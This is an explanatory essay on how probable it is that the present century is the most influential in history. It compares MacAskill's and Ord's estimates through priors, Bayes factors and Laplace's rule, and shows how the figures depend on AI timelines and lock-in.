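# How likely is it that this is the most influential century? Numerical estimates and their dependence on AI timelines

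## What is being estimated, and what goes into the estimate?

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He had claimed as early as 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, but he never argued for this at length. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill tried to define the claim precisely enough to estimate its probability. He was sceptical, and put the probability at 0.1% to 1% after weighing the evidence. Toby Ord, who has written a book on threats to humanity's survival, replied in the comments under the post. His method of choosing a starting probability gives 2.5% or 5%, before considering any evidence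 specific to our time.

Comparing those ranges takes some care because one is a probability updated on the evidence, the other is a prior, and the two philosophers gave probabilities for different claims.

Two views of the present make the hypothesis attractive. On the Time of Perils view, humanity has the technology to destroy itself, is not yet wise enough to avoid doing so, and will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries. On the Value Lock-In view, some technology, most likely AI, will soon let whoever controls it fix the values that govern the rest of history. The Time of Perils view supports the hypothesis only if the high risk of extinction is temporary and people can reduce it. If the risk stays high forever, there is no vast future to protect, and if nobody can lower it, an altruist has no special influence by living now.

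### Influence

MacAskill uses "influential" more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which an influential century is one where a lot happened. If you could send a small amount of extra resources to an altruist who cares about the very long-run future, in one of two periods, the more influential period is the one you would rather send them to. The recipient has to spend the resources on direct work, and may not invest them or use them to build a movement. To keep the unit the same across periods, MacAskill suggests a megajoule of stored energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future. The hypothesis is then that an extra unit of direct work does more long-run good in this century than in any other.

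The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but about five times as many people were alive in it, so a single altruist could have had more effect in the seventeenth. Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, did not live at an influential time.

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) uses a numerical example to show how knowledge affects influence. Suppose a donor today has a 60% chance of picking the right use for a unit of resources, where the right use is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Someone in the future with better information has an 80% chance. The expected value is 0.6 now and 0.8 later, so the later person is more influential, and the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass the resources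 on. Even a century in which everything gets decided can therefore rate low on influence if the people in it can't tell which outcomes to work towards.

People who care about the far future want an answer because they have a reason to spend now if the present is unusually influential, and a reason to save if some later time is more influential.

MacAskill's definition does not clearly separate direct work from investment. Andreas Mogensen (2022), a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, where MacAskill also worked, points out in his reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis*, that MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct work. It is hard to see why the two should be classed differently. The obvious fix is to call any spending with a distant payoff an investment, but then everything a longtermist does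 is investment and there is no direct work left to measure. How values work is classified could change the ranking of centuries quite a bit. A century in which a world religion began ranks very high if spreading values is direct work, and much lower if it isn't.

Mogensen also objects to what MacAskill's hypothesis implies about survival. In the 2020 version, MacAskill claims that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this would also know that humanity survives for a very long time, and would have no reason to hurry about extinction risk. Parfit, by contrast, was thinking of a period in which survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which someone can accept while thinking extinction quite likely. So at least two hypotheses share the same name, and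 they need not have the same probability.

### Transformative AI and lock-in

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave this definition in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The definition specifies the size of the effect but not the kind of system that produces it. Transformative AI is therefore a broader category than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do whatever people can do, or superintelligence, which would far outstrip people.

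Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complains that people hear "fourth industrial revolution" and think of something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars. Even so, nobody could use the comparison to test on a given day whether AI had become transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, leave it unclear what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to. Forecasters therefore often ask about AGI or "high-level machine intelligence"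 instead. How useful those forecasts are here depends on how closely such a system is linked to a transformed world.

Lock-in is an event after which the values or institutions that govern the long-run future can hardly change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it more carefully, saying that a feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, adopts this as the best available definition after rejecting two simpler ones. The first, a state that society *cannot* leave, excludes cases where rulers could give up control but never do. The second defines lock-in as a state that persists, so it leaves out turning points after which things keep changing. For instance, whether the United States or China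 comes to dominate after the creation of superintelligence might shape the whole future, even if the winner's form of government went on changing for centuries.

MacAskill's central case of how AI would make this possible is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives that AGI control of the police and the army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and drift, it reloads the original AGI to check that they have kept its goals. Past regimes decayed partly because founders died and successors wanted other things, and this arrangement removes both causes.

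No sharp boundary separates lock-in from ordinary historical influence, as MacAskill accepts. Two forecasters can agree about every concrete event and still give different probabilities of lock-in, because one counts a partial narrowing of the options as lock-in and the other doesn't.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The debate contains three separate propositions:

1. Transformative AI arrives this century.
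2. A lock-in or an extinction happens this century.
3. This century is the most influential there will ever be.

An item on the list need not follow from the one above it. AI could remake the economy and leave the world's values as unsettled as before. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this is the most important century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in and extinction could also happen without AI. An engineered pathogen could kill everyone, and MacAskill's list of possible future hinges includes a final world war that leaves a single global culture.

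Lock-in this century also wouldn't guarantee that this century is the most influential. People alive now might be unable to do anything useful about it, or an earlier century might have had a better opportunity. MacAskill's 2025 essay raises the possibility that the American founders' liberal values will last for an extremely long time because the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into the order that follows. In that case, the lock-in would happen this century, but some of the influence over it would have come from people in the eighteenth.

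A lock-in might also never happen, whereas some century must be the most influential (ties aside), even if no century matters very much. MacAskill made a similar point in reply to Ord, saying that they were setting starting probabilities for different propositions. Strictly, Ord's 2.5% and 5% are chances that a decisive event such as lock-in or extinction first happens this century, but he applies them to the hinge hypothesis. He argues that such an event would give its century a decent chance of being the most influential, so long as people could affect how it went. That seems right, but a full calculation needs a number for that chance.

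### Prior, posterior and Bayes factor

A *prior* is the probability of a claim before taking some body of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

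posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a commuter's train is late one morning in ten. The prior probability that it is late today is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The commuter arrives to find the platform unusually crowded, which happens on 60% of mornings when the train is late and 10% of mornings when it is on time. The Bayes factor is 60/10 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 6/15 = 40%. Counting mornings gives the same answer. Out of 100 mornings, the platform is crowded on six of the ten when the train is late and nine of the 90 when it is on time, so the train is late on six of the 15 crowded mornings.

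Now suppose the train is late only one morning in a thousand. The same crowd, with the same Bayes factor of 6, moves the odds from 1 to 999 up to 6 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.6%. The evidence is as strong as it was before and the commuter should still expect the train on time. Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and Ord has this form, which is why so much of it concerns the prior. (Anyone checking MacAskill's 2020 text should know that a footnote there gives the formula for posterior odds under the name "Bayes factor". The two coincide only when the prior is 50%.)

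Whether a fact belongs in the prior or counts as evidence is partly a matter of convention. Humanity seems to be early in its history, and the present population is small compared with the number of people who may ever live. MacAskill treats these facts as evidence that should raise a low prior, though he told Ord he would understand someone building them into the prior instead. Either approach works as long as the facts are counted only once. A Bayes factor meant for MacAskill's prior can't be applied unadjusted to Ord's, which already makes some allowance for how few people have lived so far.

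Estimates also change as evidence accumulates. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said that he had moved away from his earlier scepticism. He had informally tracked whether long-run trends or detailed models of a situation predicted events better, and thought the detailed models had done better on Covid, solar power and AI progress. The 0.1% to 1% range is therefore his view as of 2019.

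### The three inputs, and the dates attached to them

An estimate based on AI needs a prior for the hinge hypothesis, a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and a lock-in probability, meaning the probability of lock-in given that such AI arrives. People who agree on one of these can disagree widely about the others. For example, a researcher may be confident that AGI is close but doubt that it will settle anything about the distant future.

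Forecasts also cover different periods. A forecast "by 2050" covers the next 24 years, while one for "this century" covers the next 74. MacAskill's 2025 essay cites forecasts from the site Metaculus of 77% for AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition of AGI, which leaves 13 percentage points between 2045 and 2100. Using the 2045 figure in a claim about the whole century omits those points, and the omission would be much larger for a forecaster who expects AI to come late.

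Transformative AI could also arrive in one century and lead to lock-in only in the next. Muehlhauser notes that AI might have started a change as large as the industrial revolution by a certain date without that change having finished by then. If transformative AI arrived in 2095 but the institutions it made possible became entrenched only in the 2110s, the forecast of AI this century would be correct even though lock-in happened in the next.

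## How did MacAskill arrive at 0.1% to 1%?

MacAskill gave the range in a footnote to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* without calculating it directly. He calculated a prior of 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and argued that the case for the hinge hypothesis was too weak to raise such a prior to 10%. He then judged that some general facts about our time raise it to between 0.1% and 1%. He added that the range "feels very made-up and very unstable".

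MacAskill counted any probability above 10% as significant confidence that this is the most influential century. That threshold matters because he was arguing with people whose estimates were much higher. His impression was that many people who worry about the long-run future would have said more than 30%.

### The prior, and how far it is from 10%

MacAskill started with how long civilisation could last. He took a trillion years as an early estimate for the end of time, because stars will have stopped forming naturally by then, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving that long:

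1 trillion years × 0.01% = 100 million years = 1 million centuries

This is a lower bound on the expected number of centuries, since it leaves out every future in which civilisation lasts a long time but ends before the trillion years have passed. If each of a million centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

He thought this prior was too low, because people in the last century of a civilisation have hardly any future left to influence, which makes that century a much worse candidate than the first. So he also tried spreading the probability evenly over only the first tenth of history, or 100,000 centuries, which gives a prior of 1 in 100,000. He used this higher figure for the rest of the argument, but said he really didn't know what the right prior was.

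A prior of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999, and a posterior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from the first to the second requires a Bayes factor of 99,999/9 = 11,111, which MacAskill rounds to 10,000. The table gives the factors for other targets. The entries 11,111 and 100 correspond to figures he published, and the others follow from the same odds formula.

| Prior | Factor needed to reach 0.1% | To reach 1% | To reach 10% |
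|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,010 | 11,111 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 10,101 | 111,111 |

For comparison, MacAskill says that a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05 has a Bayes factor of around 3, under certain reasonable assumptions. (A p-value of 0.05 means that a result at least as striking would turn up one time in 20 if the treatment did nothing.) A factor of 3 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 0.003%. By a common convention, a factor of 100 is "decisive". The arguments for the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In views are informal. They mostly don't rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them closely. MacAskill couldn't see why they should be much stronger evidence than one well-run trial, let alone 3,000 times as strong.

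The comparison makes a Bayes factor of 10,000 seem harder to reach than it is. Bayes factors multiply when the evidence is independent, so nine separate trials with a factor of 3 each have a combined factor of 19,683. But informal arguments about AI are rarely independent. For example, five arguments for lock-in that all assume AI will soon far surpass people can all fail if that assumption is wrong.

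### The ordered deck

A low prior doesn't settle the matter by itself, because people often rightly come to believe improbable things. If you shuffle a pack of 52 cards and deal them face up, whatever sequence appears had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, and you would still be right to believe you saw it. But if the cards came out in perfect order, with the clubs running from two to ace, then the diamonds, and so on, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack, even though a shuffle is as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

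MacAskill calls the claim that a well-shuffled pack came out in perfect order "fishy", not just unlikely. A claim is fishy when another hypothesis explains the evidence well and isn't wildly improbable itself. In this case, the dealer may have forgotten to shuffle, and an unshuffled pack has a decent chance of being in order. Even a one in a million chance that the dealer forgot is vastly higher than the 1 in 10^68 chance that a shuffled pack comes out in order. A particular jumbled sequence is just as unlikely, but it isn't fishy because no similar hypothesis explains it.

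MacAskill argued that we should be suspicious if we seem to live at the most influential time ever, because bad reasoning could easily lead us to that conclusion. He would be less suspicious of someone who concluded that they lived in the 1,047th most influential century, since no obvious mistake leads to that answer. Several mistakes could lead people to choose their own century. Current events are more vivid than future ones involving institutions nobody has yet imagined. People who want the world to take extinction risk seriously, as MacAskill does, have a motive to overstate it. And people have often overrated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles. MacAskill acknowledged that these were anecdotes, and he wanted someone to study how often people overreact and underreact. In the 2022 chapter, he added an example from ancient China. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin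 dynasty, urged his ruler to annex the feudal states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

### One misleading century in a hundred

MacAskill also put a number on this suspicion. Suppose that people living at the real hinge would certainly see evidence of it, and that people at any other time have a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing evidence. The Bayes factor is then 1/0.01 = 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of about 1 in 1,000. Out of 100,000 centuries, the hinge and about 1,000 others would look like the hinge, so a century that looks like the hinge has roughly a 1 in 1,001 chance of being it.

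MacAskill got the 1% by supposing that just one century in the past 10,000 years would have given its inhabitants seemingly strong evidence that they were at the hinge, an assumption he considered conservative. His candidates for such a century include the lifetimes of Moses, the Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If ten of those hundred centuries had produced a false alarm, the factor would be 10 and the posterior 1 in 10,000.

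Historians could never have found enough evidence to raise the result of this calculation to 10%. That would require a false-alarm rate below one century in about 11,000, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 2,000 centuries, too few to establish such a low rate even if none had contained a false alarm. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior here as well. The 1% figure also treats all strong-seeming evidence alike. A new religion and a weapon that could kill everyone might both persuade people that they live at the hinge, but knowing the false-alarm rate for one is little help in estimating the rate for the other.

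A commenter on the post pointed to the opposite error, in which people dismiss signs that their own time is unusual. Lucretius and, much later, Isaac Newton noticed the rapid invention around them but explained it away, reasoning that humanity was young and still catching up. MacAskill replied that such false negatives give no reason for a high posterior. He is right on his own figures, because if people at the real hinge can fail to notice it, the probability of the evidence given a hinge is below 1, which lowers the Bayes factor.

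### The simulation calculation

MacAskill also considered an explanation other than bad reasoning for why we seem to live at the hinge of history. We might be in a computer simulation run by our descendants. Academics today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and people with enormous computing power might likewise simulate crucial periods more often than dull ones. If so, seeming to live at the hinge would be evidence that we are simulated.

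A small model shows how much this could matter. The weights are illustrative and are not MacAskill's. Give the hinge hypothesis a prior weight of 0.001, a simulation 0.1, and the possibility that the arguments for a hinge are wrong but convincing 0.01. Assume that each would make the world look just as it does, and that there are no other explanations. The weights add up to 0.111, so the posteriors are:

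- hinge: 0.001/0.111 = 0.9%
- simulation: 0.1/0.111 = 90%
- wrong but convincing arguments: 0.01/0.111 = 9%

The 0.9% estimate falls inside MacAskill's range, but a much lower weight on simulation would move it above that range. Cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the probability of the hinge to 8.3%, and ruling out simulation raises it to 9.1%. If the weight stays at 0.1 but the prior for the hinge drops from 0.001 to MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, the probability falls to 0.009%. It is hard to see what evidence could settle whether the weight on simulation should be 0.1 or 0.001.

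MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on simulations and preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that the arguments for a hinge are not very strong. He mentioned simulations because the case for reducing extinction risk is much weaker if we are in one, so the probability that matters for deciding what to do is that we are at the hinge *and* not in a simulation.

In the comments, Carl Shulman replied that simulations don't reduce the total impact of people at the real most influential time. Suppose those people can influence 10^60 future lives and also appear in 10^50 simulations, where they affect only their own lives. People in an ordinary period influence 10^55 future lives and appear in 10^42 simulations. Anyone choosing how everybody in their apparent position should act would still care mostly about the 10^60 future lives. MacAskill answered that simulations might still change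 priorities. If simulators recreate the most influential time 1,000 times as often as the twentieth most influential, but the first is less than 1,000 times as influential, the possibility of being at the twentieth deserves relatively more attention. Another commenter objected that this depends on estimating your chance of being real and then counting only what your own copy causes, and that someone choosing one policy for all their copies, real and simulated, would still prioritize the most influential time.

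### The evidence that raises the number

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists five facts or trends that favour the hypothesis. We live early in history, and earlier generations can shape the values of later ones. Economic and technological growth is unusually fast. The long-run trend suggests that growth will soon reach its highest rate ever and then slow down. Everyone lives on one planet, which makes cooperation easier and extinction more likely. MacAskill calls these "outside-view" arguments, meaning that they rely on broad patterns rather than a particular story about AI or extinction. He thought that together they should move a person a long way from the prior, and in a footnote he puts the result at 0.1% to 1%.

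MacAskill didn't publish a Bayes factor for any of these considerations. Reaching 0.1% to 1% from a prior of 1 in 100,000 requires a combined factor of 100 to 1,010, and from a prior of 1 in a million, 1,001 to 10,101. All of these factors count as decisive evidence under the convention he quoted. So he treated general facts about growth and planets as decisive while comparing the arguments about AI to a single trial. He had some reason to, because anyone can check that growth is fast and that we live on one planet. But the step from "growth is unusually fast" to "this is when a unit of resources does the most good" is as informal as anything in the case for lock-in.

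The chapter explains the growth argument more fully, and MacAskill calls it the strongest argument for the hypothesis. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by even 2% a year for another 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, which is implausible. Fast growth must therefore be a brief phase. MacAskill argues that someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase should see at least a 10% chance that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years.

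He stops there, but his range follows from dividing the probability evenly among the 100 centuries in ten thousand years. A total of 10% gives 0.1% per century, and a total of 100% gives 1%. MacAskill doesn't say he reached his range this way, but it is the closest to a derivation that his published reasoning allows, and it doesn't use the trillion years.

One commenter on the 2019 post thought that growth deserved still more weight. Output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude over human history, and the growth rate has risen by three or four. If the rate rose tenfold again, output could grow by another nine orders of magnitude in a single century, more than in all of history so far. The commenter thought the chance of another such revolution within the next century was certainly above 10%. However, such a revolution could happen without anyone being able to steer it.

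MacAskill had doubts about these arguments. Fast growth sets the next few thousand years apart from the rest of the future, but it doesn't set this century apart from the next one. It may even reduce the influence of people with long-term aims, because rapid change ruins long-term plans. Living on one planet matters less than it seems, since an asteroid strike has a yearly probability of about one in 100 million and a hostile superintelligence could probably follow people to a second planet. Civilisation may also stay compact for a long time. Even after people start to settle the solar system, one group could still reach everyone else fairly easily, because light takes only about an hour to cross the full width of the asteroid belt.

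### The correction, and the move from centuries to people

In March 2020, MacAskill added a correction to the post. His original wording took one over the *expected* number of centuries, which is not a valid way to average over futures of different lengths. He had meant that if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. If it lasts a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries, the prior is 1 in 10 billion.

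The overall prior then depends on how probable each value of n is. MacAskill avoided estimating those probabilities by narrowing the claim to say that we live in the most influential century *and* have an enormous future ahead of us. He thought this was fair to his opponents because, on the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In views, the combined claim is probably true if people act wisely this century. Anyone who holds either view should therefore give it a significant probability.

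The 1/n rule follows from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says roughly that, before looking at any evidence about who or when you are, you should treat yourself as a random pick from all the people in your world. If 5.4 million people live in Scotland, your prior for being among its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million.

Sampling people suggests asking about people, and MacAskill had already moved that way in his 2019 reply to Ord. A crowded century is more likely to contain something decisive, but each person in it has a smaller share of control. Asking whether *you* are among the most influential people ever accounts for both effects. His example was a place among the top 100,000 out of the first 100 billion people, which has a prior of 1 in a million. In a 2020 working paper, MacAskill made this the main version of the hypothesis, and the 2022 chapter has the same numbers:

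1. The Earth stays habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people.
2. People settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, with as many people at each. That makes a trillion trillion.
3. The prior for being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack.
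4. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million, which is roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

Raising a probability from one in 100 million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million, roughly three million times the Bayes factor of the trial with a p-value of 0.05.

These far smaller priors are for a different claim, about individual people rather than centuries, so they don't mean that MacAskill had become more sceptical about this century. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come, and ten billion of them live in this century. The chance that the most influential of them is among those ten billion is 1 in 10,000. The chance that one particular person is among the top million is 1 in 100 million. Applying the second number to a question about centuries makes the hypothesis look thousands of times less likely than it should.

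The chapter gives no posterior to compare with 0.1% to 1%. MacAskill says only that the hypothesis is "quite unlikely to be true". *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a forum post about the chapter, regrets the omission and shows how much the prior depends on which period the present is compared with. If nobody can pass resources on for more than about 1,000 years, the rest of the trillion years hardly matters to a donor. If spending beats saving in just one 20-year period of the next 1,000 years, the prior for being in that period now is 1 in 50. MacAskill accepted that this kind of comparison is what matters for action. But he thought it still unlikely, a priori, that the best moment in the next 1,000 years is today. He also pointed out that anyone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the whole future is committed anyway to the stronger claim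 that this is the most influential time ever.

### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen proposes requiring only a large *expected* future population, not actual survival. He shows that the argument from a tiny prior then no longer works, because a modest chance of early extinction raises the prior enormously. With a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, he calculates a prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

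MacAskill's narrower claim still counts against the views of many of the people he was arguing with. Someone who is 30% confident that we live at the hinge, and who thinks a vast future would follow in half of those cases, has to give the combined claim a probability of 15%. If MacAskill is right that it deserves far less than 10%, that person is overconfident. The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly die out.

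Mogensen also considers whether MacAskill could get a low prior from the past alone. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000 even if nobody comes after us. Mogensen doubts that this helps, because a donor choosing between spending and saving needs to know how we compare with future people, who can receive the savings. Past people matter only as evidence about that comparison. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

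That belief comes from MacAskill's separate argument for saving, in which influence has grown along with knowledge and will continue to grow. Mogensen objects that self-sampling makes it improbable that we are the most influential people *so far*, just as it makes the hinge hypothesis improbable. He also finds it unclear whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that our own probabilities determine how much good a past person could have expected to do, yet he treats the ignorance of Europeans in 1600 as reducing their influence. Mogensen suggests imagining that the past person tries to do the most good according to their own beliefs, then judging the result by ours. Even with this change, the historical trend would give no reason to save if the good that people could do by investing had risen exactly in step with the good they could do directly.

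### A wide prior and a narrow answer

The chapter's two priors for people are ten orders of magnitude apart, but the top of MacAskill's posterior range is only ten times the bottom. In a comment thread cited in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Greg Lewis asked where the extra precision came from. Evidence that raises a prior of one in 100 million to 0.1% has a Bayes factor of about 100,000. The same evidence would raise a prior of one in a million trillion to only one in 10 trillion. If MacAskill doesn't know which prior is right, he shouldn't be able to say that the answer is near 0.1%.

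Lewis also thought that the chapter's argument, taken at face value, leads to a much lower number. Evidence with a Bayes factor below 100 can't raise a prior of one in 100 million above one in a million. A person could then more or less dismiss early transformative AI and the standard stories about superintelligence without examining them. They could also have dismissed nuclear winter before any scientist had modelled it. Lewis took this as a sign that the argument had gone wrong, because a guess about how many people will ever live shouldn't be evidence about the climate.

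MacAskill replied that his central estimate was around 0.1%, not one in a million. He said we should update enormously on the combined facts that we are early, live on one planet and have very fast growth. He added that he hadn't meant to sound confident about the exact figure.

Lewis replied more sharply that people who take the hinge hypothesis seriously already know that we are early and live on one planet, and take this into account when weighing the arguments about AI. In his view, MacAskill removes those facts, which makes the prior tiny, and then faults the arguments about AI for not closing the gap, even though he closes most of it himself by putting the facts back. MacAskill made some small changes to the chapter in response. He thought Lewis was not entirely fair to call his procedure a bait-and-switch, because the simulation idea has no force until a person notices how improbable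 it is to live on a single planet.

Lewis seems to have the stronger case about the AI arguments. If the general facts alone bring the probability to between 0.1% and 1%, as the 2019 footnote suggests, reaching 10% takes a further Bayes factor of 111 from the bottom of the range or 11 from the top. Those are still large factors for informal arguments to justify, but they are roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the 11,111 that MacAskill used to make such arguments look hopeless.

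Another participant in the discussion asked how much of the 0.1% came from worlds in which MacAskill's way of setting the prior is correct. If he is 80% confident in a model that gives the hinge hypothesis almost no chance, nearly all of his credence in the hypothesis must come from the other 20%. For the total to lie between 0.1% and 1%, the other models would have to average between 0.5% and 5%. This would explain how he could be so unsure of the prior and still give such a narrow range, because changing the prior from one in 100 million to one in a million trillion would hardly alter the total. The figure would then depend on how far he trusts the other models, and hardly at all on the number of future centuries and people. His trust has shifted in this way since 2019, towards detailed models.

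## How did Ord arrive at 2.5% to 5%?

Ord accepted much of MacAskill's argument, including that the available evidence was too weak to overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000. But he objected to the prior itself, which spreads the probability evenly over the centuries up to an end point that someone has to choose. He preferred to estimate the chance of a decisive event in the next stretch of history, given that none has happened so far. By a decisive event he meant something like extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, which rules out later events of the same kind. Counting history in centuries gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000, depending on which of two rules he uses, while counting it in human lives gives 1 in 20 or 1 in 40.

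### An unknown chance per century

Suppose first that everyone knows the chance of the event, and that it is 1% in every century until the event happens. The probability that the event comes in the first century is 1%. For the hundredth century it is 0.99^99 × 1%, or 0.37%, because 99 centuries have to pass without the event first. For the five-hundredth it is below 0.01%. The people who reach any century face the same 1% chance, but early centuries are more likely to contain the event because an extinction or a lock-in prevents a later one.

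In practice nobody knows the chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, handled this kind of ignorance by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and then updating on what happens. If the chance per period is p, a run of n quiet periods has probability (1 − p)^n. Large values of p make a long run almost impossible, so each quiet period shifts belief towards small values. The chance of the event in the next period is the average of p, weighted by how well each value predicts the run:

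∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The rule gives 1/2 before any observations, 1/3 after one quiet period and 1/10 after eight. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, gives a simple way to remember the rule, which is to imagine that you had already seen one period with the event and one without before the count began. After n quiet periods, you would then have seen the event in one of n + 2 periods.

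Ord gave a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on using Laplace's rule to set priors for unprecedented events, but in his reply to MacAskill he preferred a variant that uses the Jeffreys prior. This prior gives each value of p a weight proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so values close to 0 or 1 count for more than values in between. Ord thinks extreme chances are more common than middling ones. The same averaging then gives 1/(2n + 2), which is equivalent to adding half an imaginary event and half an imaginary quiet period to the record. When n is large, this is about half of Laplace's figure, so the choice made Ord's case slightly harder.

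A later commenter argued that someone who knows nothing about the world should use an exponential distribution instead, because they should give the same answer about the next ten days whether they wake up tomorrow or a century from now. The exponential is the only continuous distribution with that property, since its chance per period never changes. However, if you don't know the rate, you have to average over many exponentials, and the average falls more slowly than any single one, as it does under Laplace's rule.

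Ord also said that his model gives each order of magnitude of time an equal unconditional chance of containing the event. Under Laplace's rule, these chances are equal, at about 90% each, only if each one assumes that the event hasn't happened before that stretch begins. Without that assumption, the first ten centuries have a 91% chance of containing the event, the next 90 an 8% chance, and the 900 after that a 0.9% chance. So the rule favours early times even more than his description suggests.

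### Counting lives instead of years

*Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance that the next one will, and the Jeffreys version gives 1 in 4,002. Ord rounds these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, because the extra 2 comes only from dividing time into centuries.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain where that artefact comes from. Two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because the first would have given a quiet decade a 1/2 chance in advance, and the second only 1/11. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. In general, after a quiet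 time T, the chance of no event in a further time t is 1/(1 + t/T). After 2,000 quiet centuries, the chance of an event in the next one is 1 in 2,001, so Ord is right that the choice of trial hardly affects his figure, though it would matter a great deal if the quiet period were short.

The unit used to measure history makes a much bigger difference. Ord wants to count lives as they end. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the next century is closer to a twentieth of human history than to a two-thousandth. Laplace's rule then gives roughly 5%, and the Jeffreys version 2.5%.

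Another commenter suggested counting the years people live, which gives 1/7 to 1/14. This range is based on an estimate that people alive today account for about 15% of all the years humans have ever lived.

| Clock | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | 1 in 4,000 (0.025%) |
| Lives | 1 in 20 (5%) | 1 in 40 (2.5%) |
| Person-years | 1 in 7 (14%) | 1 in 14 (7%) |

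The figures for lives and person-years are rough because both use the people alive today as a stand-in for the lives, or years of life, that the next century will add. If it adds 10 billion lives to the 100 billion so far, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 9%, and the equivalent formula for the Jeffreys prior gives a little under 5%.

Replacing MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 with the 1 in 2,000 from Laplace's rule multiplies the prior by 50, and measuring time in lives instead of years multiplies it by another 100. The change of unit therefore explains more of the gap between the two philosophers than the change of rule does. Measuring time in lives makes sense for events that people cause, since more people make more inventions and start more projects that could go wrong. It makes less sense for an asteroid, because the chance of an impact doesn't depend on how many people are alive. MacAskill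 agreed that there was a strong case for counting people or person-years.

With a prior this high, modest evidence is enough to reach 10%. Starting from 5% takes a Bayes factor of 2.1, and starting from 2.5% takes 4.3. The informal arguments about AI looked far too weak when the required factor was 11,111, but now they only have to be about as strong as MacAskill's single trial, which has a factor of 3.

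### The strongest person who will ever live

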